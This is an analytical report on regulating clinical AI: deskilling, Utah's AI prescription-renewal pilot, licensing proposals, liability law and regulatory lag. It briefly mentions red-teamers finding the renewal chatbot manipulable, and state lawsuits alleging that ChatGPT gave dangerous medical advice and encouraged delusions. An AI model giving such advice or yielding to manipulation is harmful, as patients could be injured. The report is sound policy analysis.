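Supervision looks better in studies of working clinics. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial and clinicians in Nairobi kept the final decision and did better with AI than without it. Neither study tested the software alone, so they don't show that the doctor was necessary. The Nairobi clinicians wrote down their own assessment before the tool commented on it, which may avoid some automation bias because they already had a view of their own to defend.

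### Loss of skill

Reviewers may lose skill as they use the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it for only some examinations.

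The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without AI.

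This was an observational study, so the cause is uncertain. The centres performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from those examined earlier. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention once they were used to a machine pointing out growths, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

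Under either explanation, if a system fails or a hospital switches it off, the doctors who take over may perform worse than they did before it arrived. Doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, in 2026 that academic hospitals should study this "never-skilling" as well as deskilling. Hospitals could reserve some examinations for doctors working without AI and track their results, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system for a capable overseer, but neither it nor the American laws require anyone to check that the overseer remains capable.

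### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions without human review. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The renewal service started in January 2026. It offers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals to Utah residents who already have a prescription from a licensed clinician.

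The list had about 190 drugs, including birth control, common antidepressants, and treatments for blood pressure and diabetes. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, patients pay $4 per renewal. The system cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says the state also excluded painkillers, stimulants for attention disorders and injections.

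The patient first verifies their identity and location, and the system looks for the prescription in a national pharmacy database. The chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends renewal. Otherwise it refers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors, whom the patient can also request at any time.

The contract for Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot set out three phases of review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they took effect and the next 1,000 afterwards, with random checks to follow. The state later tightened the first phase, and each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence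 Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Accounts of the second phase differ. In April the state described it as a review soon after each prescription is issued. In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases, which would be much less likely to catch a patient's wrong prescription than reviewing every one.

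Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against this use of the AI. It also relaxed several telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Privacy law, the duty to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and patients' right to sue remain.

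Under one waiver in the agreement, the division will not discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This removes part of the doctor's accountability, at least as far as their licence is concerned, even though the state's FAQ presents the doctor's name as a safeguard because it means a practitioner is accountable for every order.

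### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the program only after its launch. It argued that every refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that the drug no longer works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years.

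The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The reply addressed the board's concern about current patients but not its concern about later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. The board has since formed a working group that meets with the state's AI office to discuss pilots.

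Security was another concern, because an outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found that users might be able to manipulate it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page responds that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. This is reasonable reassurance for honest patients, but a service that issues prescriptions will also attract people who try to deceive it.

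In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record, which can show failing kidneys or a new pregnancy that a pharmacy database does not. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded that full records matter most in long-term illness, the pilot's intended use, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit. The office argued that the pilot already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most, that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with little information, and that the pilot would produce valuable data. It also warned that a strict requirement would limit access for people with no primary care provider, about 22% of adults in Utah.

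The argument about the list is weak because the memorandum also proposed requiring laboratory results for several drugs still on the list, including two blood thinners and a diuretic. The memorandum recommended removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the state has since removed it and butalbital, a headache drug. These changes show that critics' objections had an effect and that the original list was less cautious than the state had suggested.

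### What the first results mean

The state published five months of results in May. The table uses percentages from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to show what would happen to 1,000 requests.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
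| Pass to a doctor | Thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare reported that a second doctor then reviewed the disagreements, and that at least one of the two doctors approved in 97% of cases. Because the second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Even at 97%, about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals would have had neither doctor's approval.

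Utah set a higher bar for Legion Health, whose system checks for signs such as mania and suicidal thoughts. The company needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither of Doctronic's published figures would meet the 98% threshold.

Agreement is also a limited measure of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each case from what the AI had collected, so they could miss the same things the AI missed. Given the experiments on wrong advice, some of them probably agreed too readily. The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar point in a June letter urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

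The samples are also small. If a group of drugs reaches 250 renewals with no serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious harm, but a doctor was checking every case, so this is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone. A fair test would also compare the AI with ordinary renewals, which busy doctors often approve with little review, and with what happens to people who run out of medicine. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, and it has since begun an independent evaluation.

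Doctronic was still in its first phase in August. Its initial 12-month term ended in October, and according to the state's FAQ, any continuation requires a separate decision. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported on 9 October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the wider program. One of the newer pilots goes beyond prescription renewals by letting Nolla Health's system diagnose mild acne and choose a cream for it, although two doctors must at first approve every prescription.

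### A licence for software

In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that a new federal office license clinical AI that acts on its own, roughly as states license doctors. Bergman explained the proposed licensing stages to Penn LDI.

| Stage | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Passes the three-part US licensing examination | Scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts, and passes any relevant specialty examinations |
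| Supervised practice | Residency in a hospital | A set number of patients in a clinic, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Scope | Broad in law, narrower in each hospital | Defined tasks in a defined setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing |
| Renewal | Periodic, with continuing education | Every one or two years, with monitoring throughout |

The FDA's competency tests also use examinations followed by supervised work, but they would govern the sale of a device, while a licence would govern what the system is allowed to do for patients. Bergman supports licensing because there is a shortage of doctors. He argues that AI that assists doctors can stretch the existing workforce only so far, and that a rural clinic that has lost its physicians needs a system that can handle routine cases itself.

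The proposal uses human reviewers in a more defensible way than many laws do. During supervised practice, reviewers measure how often the system is wrong, and the system gains independence only if the results are good. A permanent reviewer, by contrast, has to catch every mistake. Reviewers who are measuring errors can work on a sample, take their time and give their own answer before they see the AI's, which removes much of the automation bias. In Utah's first phase, the same doctors have to measure the error rate and catch every mistake at the same time.

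Examinations are the weakest part. A model can answer medical questions correctly and still fail to help patients who do not know what to tell it, as the British experiment with untrained users showed. The median candidate is also an odd standard, because examiners take for granted abilities that every human candidate has, such as noticing that a patient looks grey and is sweating.

Software can also be copied, so a fault in a licensed model could reach every clinic that uses it on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms some of the few thousand patients on one practice's list. A correction reaches every clinic just as fast. Because a fault could spread so widely, the supervised period must be much larger than a junior doctor's. It must also cover several kinds of clinic, since a result from one may not hold in another.

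Updates are harder to fit into a licensing scheme, because a company may replace the foundation model after the system passes its examination, whereas a doctor who passed last year is still the same person. If every new model counted as a new applicant, each would need another period of supervised practice and might be obsolete before it was licensed. If new models never counted as new applicants, the licence would cover software that nobody had examined. A workable rule would probably require repeat examinations for each update, which take hours, and new supervised practice only when the system's answers or scope changed substantially.

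Another objection is that nobody can discipline software. The threat of losing their careers encourages doctors to be careful, but it has no effect on a program. The regulator would instead have to fine the company or suspend the licence. Suspension would protect patients quickly, but a regulator may hesitate to use it because it could close a rural clinic that depends on the system and leave a town without care.

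The division between state and federal power already causes trouble, because states license people, the FDA authorises devices, and an AI that prescribes resembles both. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Dinsmore reported that the FDA declined to comment on the pilot because it considered it outside its remit. Under the FDA's four criteria, however, the system would probably not count as decision support excluded from device regulation, because it deals directly with patients and is meant to make decisions by itself. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) in July that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots.

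Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have already introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a template for such laws, would create a state Board of Autonomous Medical Practice and forbid rules that protect human practitioners' incomes. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, officials there are considering a "digital residency" that the state would monitor after the FDA had evaluated the system's training. Bressman, who proposed licensing AI before Bergman's group did, told Penn LDI that states should set clear standards and not let developers choose the terms.

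Bergman wants Congress to make federal certification binding on the states, while leaving them in control of supervision, enforcement and scope of practice. This would prevent a company from looking for the most lenient state, but it would also end experiments like Utah's unless the federal office allowed them. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs only if both the state and the FDA had authorised it. That would close the gap between the two systems far more simply, but the bill doesn't require an examination or supervised practice, or set a date for renewal.

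## Who pays when clinical AI causes harm

A patient injured by clinical AI can usually claim compensation under existing law, even without legislation specific to AI. Negligence law, known as malpractice law when the defendant is a health professional, makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability law makes companies pay for harm from defective products, often even if the company was careful.

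Suppose an AI program marks nothing on a woman's screening mammogram, the radiologist accepts that result and clears her, and 14 months later she is diagnosed with breast cancer. An expert reviewing the original mammogram can see the tumour. The patient could claim against the radiologist, the hospital and the program's maker, but would have to prove something different against each.

| Defendant | What she must prove | Where proof is hard |
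|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent radiologist would have found the tumour, and earlier treatment would have changed the outcome | Nobody can observe what earlier treatment would have done |
| Hospital | It is responsible for the doctor's mistake, or it chose, set up or monitored the program carelessly | Few agreed standards exist for what a hospital should check |
| Maker | The program was defective, and the defect caused the late diagnosis | Even a good program misses some cancers, and the maker holds the test data |

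### The claim against the doctor

American courts generally ask whether the doctor took the care that a reasonable doctor in the same specialty would have taken. English courts start from the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. Quinn's *Adapting to the Future* explains that the later *Bolitho* case allows a court to reject that opinion if it is illogical.

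The program's negative result does not excuse the radiologist, who still had to examine the image. But competent radiologists sometimes miss faint tumours, and an expert who already knows where the tumour is will find it more easily. Quinn asks whether consulting AI could be another defence, since the junior doctor in *Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority* met his duty of care by asking a senior colleague to check his work. It probably should not be, because software owes patients no duty of care. The senior doctor in *Wilsher* also missed the mistake, but he did owe the patient that duty, so the patient still had a claim for his negligence.

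The woman must also show that the mistake made a difference, and courts usually require this to be more likely than not. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of survival, the delay cut it to 25%, and she dies. In England her family would probably receive nothing for her death, because she would probably have died even with prompt treatment. The House of Lords took this approach in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), when a doctor's failure to investigate a cancerous lump had reduced a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%.

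Many American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself. Under the method the highest court in Massachusetts adopted in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the family would receive 15% of the full loss, or $150,000 if that loss was valued at $1 million.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

American juries decide many of these questions, so researchers have tested how ordinary people react to a doctor's use of AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues described a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. About 650 US adults read each case. The researchers randomly varied what the AI had found and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

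| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist in the mammogram example would gain almost nothing from the program's agreement, since 63.5% and 65.2% are too close to tell apart. A radiologist who rejected a correct warning would be in a much worse position. Radiologists who know this have a reason to follow up every warning, even those they are fairly sure are false, so more healthy women would have unnecessary tests.

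When participants learned that only 1% of the AI's all-clear results were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 50% to 34%. The 1% figure may have sounded more impressive than it was, since a program that never flagged anybody could match it. A lawyer could mislead a jury with such a figure unless an expert explained it.

In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults cases in which a patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more leniently if they had accepted AI advice to give standard care than if they had rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

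Participants in both experiments read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and a judge's instructions and then deliberate. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury decides them. The comparisons between groups are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### The claim against the hospital

Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer generally pays for the negligence of its employees. In the NHS, the hospital therefore normally pays if its radiologist was careless. Many American radiologists are independent contractors, which makes it harder to sue the hospital successfully, although some courts hold a hospital responsible if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for it.

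Quinn considers treating AI as the hospital's agent, so that the hospital would pay for the program's mistakes as it does for a doctor's. But vicarious liability depends on someone else committing a legal wrong. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group of lawyers, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. To make the hospital liable in this way, courts or Parliament would have to create a new rule and decide when a program that is expected to miss one cancer in ten has done something wrong.

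The woman could instead argue that the hospital was careless. It might have switched the program on without checking that it received the right images, or given the radiologist too little time. A court could use the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance as evidence of what a reasonable hospital does, even if this hospital never adopted it. Claims about poor monitoring would be harder to win against a small hospital, which could truthfully say that it sees too few cancers to notice a decline in the program's performance.

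A contract may also determine who pays. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, warned hospitals about terms that shift liability from the developer to the buyer. A hospital that signs such terms could pay for a fault that only the developer could have corrected.

### The claim against the maker in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.) A patient who claims under the directive must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless.

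A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. The missed tumour alone does not prove a defect, because a program that works exactly as promised will still miss some. The woman could point out that courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm stays silent. The maker would reply that nobody expects a cancer detector to be perfect. She would have a better case if the program performed worse than its maker claimed.

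**Access to the records.** A claimant needs the maker's data to investigate her claim. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present technical material in an understandable form.

The Directive then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove, but the maker can try to rebut each presumption.

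| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both |

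The European Union wrote the last presumption with cases like this one in mind. In the preamble, it names innovative medical devices and machine learning as possible sources of excessive difficulty, and says that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works.

Presumptions matter because causation can be hard to prove. Suppose the maker's records show that an update cut the program's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Among 100 women with cancer, the faulty version misses 20, but the sound version would have missed about 10 of them anyway. The chance that the fault caused any one of the 20 misses is therefore about 50%, just short of "more likely than not". If the court presumes causation, the maker has to show that the program would have missed the woman's tumour even without the fault.

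The records may no longer exist, however, because the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months at minimum, and the woman learned of her cancer after 14 months. A program that lacks a legally required logging function will be presumed defective, but this presumption does not help her if the program made a log and somebody lawfully deleted it. If only the hospital has the log and she is suing only the maker, national law decides whether she can get it.

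Under the older European rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or updates under the maker's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The maker is treated as having control for as long as it can supply updates. But a better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective, so a patient whose tumour the program missed could not win just by showing that next year's version flags it.

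Older products stay under the older rules unless a substantial modification makes them legally new. What counts as substantial depends partly on product safety law, and the AI Act excludes certain changes planned at the first assessment. A maker that plans its updates carefully might therefore keep an existing program under the older rules for years.

The maker cannot exclude the patient's claim by contract or reduce what it owes her by blaming the radiologist, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the radiologist or the hospital afterwards. A hospital can also become liable as a manufacturer if it builds its own program or substantially modifies someone else's outside the maker's control. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients could therefore become responsible for the model's defects, even if the retraining makes the model more accurate locally.

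The law is less certain for chatbots, because the preamble says that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful advice about treating pain with horseradish was not a defective product. A chatbot company might compare its replies to that article, but the comparison is weak because the preamble expressly includes AI systems among software and recognises that software can cause damage when it runs. Courts will have to settle the matter.

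### Which countries are ready

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Around August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany has since published its law. As of 4 December, Austria had consulted on a draft but had no government bill before parliament.

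The delay matters because a patient generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. National versions may also differ, even though the Directive was meant to create common rules. Reed Smith noted that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", and that Finland will not let makers argue that science could not have revealed the defect at the time.

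Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. The rest of the United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity and leaves the status of standalone software unclear.

The Directive does not cover the woman's negligence claims against the radiologist and the hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act regulates how companies make and use AI and does not set up a system for compensating injured patients.

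### The claim against the maker in the United States

State law governs most American product liability claims, and states have traditionally defined a product as a physical object. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing criminal defendants was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case involving a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to continue to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

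Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers. The RISE Act, introduced in June, would protect developers from some claims if they published information about their models, and would leave professionals such as doctors responsible for how they used AI. The RISE Act would work badly in the mammogram case, because a published error rate does not help a radiologist recognise which clear result is wrong.

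If the law does not treat software as a product, a patient can still sue the developer for negligence, but she has to prove that the developer was careless. American rules on evidence help her do this by usually letting her demand internal documents and question the company's staff under oath once the case passes its early stages. She will still need expensive experts to make sense of the answers.

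FDA authorisation can block a patient's claim through preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Whether it does depends mainly on the device's route to market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a failed pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, largely because the FDA had reviewed the pacemaker's equivalence to an older device and had not imposed specific safety requirements on its design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter with full premarket approval burst in a man's artery. The court blocked his claims because state law would have added to the requirements the FDA had approved for that device. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

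Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, so preemption will rarely protect their makers from lawsuits. The law is less settled for De Novo devices, because their special controls are specific federal requirements. Patients therefore usually keep their right to sue where federal review is lightest, which is sensible. If the FDA required full premarket approval for risky generative AI, the devices would be tested more rigorously, but patients would lose many of their claims.

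### Lawsuits so far

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. Mello and Guha searched for American decisions on injuries involving any software, whether or not it used AI, and found only 51 relevant ones. Most of the recent suits contain allegations that no court has tested.

Two patients in Texas are suing over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. They allege that the AI added to it in 2021 contributed to injuries that led to strokes. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change, compared with eight before it. The figures do not show that AI was the cause, because they do not account for how often surgeons used the system. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a link.

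In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer used an algorithm to end payment for nursing care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth denies this. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota found that Medicare law preempted most of the claims but let those based on the insurance contract continue. The judge did not decide whether the algorithm had harmed anyone.

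State governments can also sue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry rules. The allegations are unproven, but the suits could lead courts to examine the safety of a product that the FDA does not review. A state can also seek changes to the product without waiting for injured users to sue.

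### Can liability fill the gaps in regulation?

Liability law applies to tools that escape device law, including note-taking software and products under FDA enforcement discretion. Judges can apply existing principles to a new system as soon as someone brings a case, while regulators may need years to write a rule. Because makers may have to pay for injuries, they have a reason to test their products even where no regulator requires it.

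The strength of that reason depends on how many injured patients claim. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. The figure is old, but if it held for AI and every claim succeeded, a maker that caused $100 million of harm would pay less than $2 million. Patients may claim even less often over AI, since many do not know whether it was used in their care.

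Claims are also slow to resolve. Studdert and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed American malpractice claims and found that resolution took an average of five years from the injury. A company could replace its foundation model several times in that period, so a judgment might concern a system no longer in use. The judgment could still establish a principle that would apply to later versions, such as a duty to warn hospitals about a known fault.

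Clinicians may carry risks they cannot control. A radiologist cannot inspect the training data or stop an update, but is the easiest person for a patient to identify. Browne Jacobson warns that insurance policies may not mention AI, which leaves doctors and hospitals unsure whether their insurers will pay. In each group that responded to Britain's National Commission, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The MHRA recorded that respondents disagreed about whether the clinician, the health care provider or the manufacturer should be liable.

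Dividing liability among the maker, the hospital and the doctor according to what each controls makes more sense than holding only one of them liable. The maker would pay for defects and bad updates, the hospital for careless installation or impossible workloads, and the doctor for ignoring something a competent colleague would have seen. The patient should not have to establish each party's share before anyone pays her. Courts could let her recover the full amount from any defendant responsible for the harm and leave the defendants to divide the cost among themselves, as the EU's Product Liability Directive already allows when several companies are liable for a defective product.

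This would still not help a woman whose cancer was missed by both a sound program and a competent radiologist, because she could not show negligence or a defect. New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault, and a similar fund for clinical AI could pay patients sooner. However, makers and hospitals would have less reason to prevent mistakes unless those with worse safety records had to pay more into the fund.

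## How long rules take and how fast the systems change

Many people complain that the law lags behind clinical AI, but few say by how much. One measure of the lag is the time from when a practice becomes common, or an official body recognises a problem, until a rule about it takes effect.

### The lag in years and months

For each rule in the table, the count starts at an early official step, such as a discussion paper or a bill. The last two rows show the pace of individual products for comparison.

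| What is timed | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) | FDA discussion paper, April 2019 | Statute, December 2022 | 3 years 8 months |
| Final guidance on PCCPs for AI devices | FDA discussion paper, April 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices | Commission proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
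| FDA guidance on generative AI devices | First advisory meeting, November 2024 | None by December 2026 | 2 years 1 month so far |
| California's law on AI-written messages to patients | Bill, February 2024 | January 2025 | 11 months |
| Ordinary 510(k) clearance of one AI device | Application | FDA decision | Median of just under 6 months |
| Major OpenAI models | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | One every 5 months on average |

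The last row also counts the models o1 and o3, which OpenAI released in between. At that pace, one company would release about 14 major models between the FDA's first paper on PCCPs and its final guidance, and about 17 between the proposal for the AI Act and the start of the Act's duties for devices. Clearing a device takes only slightly longer than the gap between two models, so most of the delay comes from writing rules rather than reviewing products.

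The figures depend on what counts as a rule. Covington noted that the first PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, well before Congress authorised them. A maker that negotiated its own plan with the FDA might therefore have waited only about a year, although other companies could hardly rely on a policy that existed only in decisions about someone else's product. Japan also began to allow such plans in 2020 (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*), so a lag of more than five years was not inevitable.

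The starting point matters less for generative AI. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of physicians using AI tools passed half between 2024 and early 2026. The lag so far is roughly one to two years, whether counted from then or from the FDA's first advisory meeting. If the FDA took as long to get from discussion paper to final guidance as it did with PCCPs, its guidance on generative AI would arrive in April 2032. This extrapolates from one case, and the agency could well move faster, but OpenEvidence gained hundreds of thousands of users in less than two and a half years.

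Existing rules can still protect patients during a long wait for new ones. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021, so a notified body checks most AI devices even before the AI Act applies to them. A general-purpose chatbot gets no such review in the meantime.

Lawmakers can also act quickly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU's ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent first appeared in the Council's and Parliament's negotiating positions in March 2026. It took effect on 2 December. The ban is narrow, and few people defend what it prohibits. Removing a rule can be quick too. The US government will end its disclosure rules for predictive tools about a year after proposing to do so.

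### Why the EU postponed its rules for devices

Makers of AI medical devices originally had until 2 August 2027 to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the date moved because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act needs.

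A standard turns a broad requirement, such as the Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy, into something a maker can test. The maker of an AI that reads mammograms, for example, needs to know how to measure accuracy and on which patients. If a maker follows an official EU standard, its product is also presumed to comply.

The European Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, or by August 2028 at the latest for products. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this condition and made the latest date the fixed start date. Companies can now plan for a known date, but the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready.

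The postponement is longer than a year for some products. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a particular model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The maker of a mammogram reader therefore has a reason not to redesign an old program, even if a redesign would make it more accurate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

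The Digital Omnibus took about eight months to pass, from proposal in November 2025 to adoption in July 2026. The AI Act took more than three years to pass and will have taken seven to start applying to medical devices.

### Why devices stayed under both laws

Annex I of the AI Act sorts product laws into two groups. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, alongside each product's own law. For products covered by Section B, the EU writes similar requirements into the product's own law. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

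Medical Device Network reported that the Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move devices as well, but the Council insisted on keeping both sets of rules. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the EU exempted industrial AI after sustained pressure from Germany. MedTech Europe is a trade association that lobbied unsuccessfully for the same treatment, so its account is not neutral, but the official explanation does not contradict it. The preamble refers to the "specific nature" of machinery and to overlapping rules, but medical devices face overlapping rules too, so this does not explain why the EU treated the two differently.

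The EU gave device makers a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already provides equal or better protection. It must not lower the overall level of protection. If the Commission meets its deadline, makers should have a year to prepare.

Device makers argue that regulating a device under two laws adds work without making patients safer. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that looks for cancer in tissue samples. Its maker must already show that the software is clinically valid and monitor it after sale, so a separate assessment of the AI would repeat the process. The association makes the same argument about glucose monitors, where the AI's risks cannot be separated from the device's.

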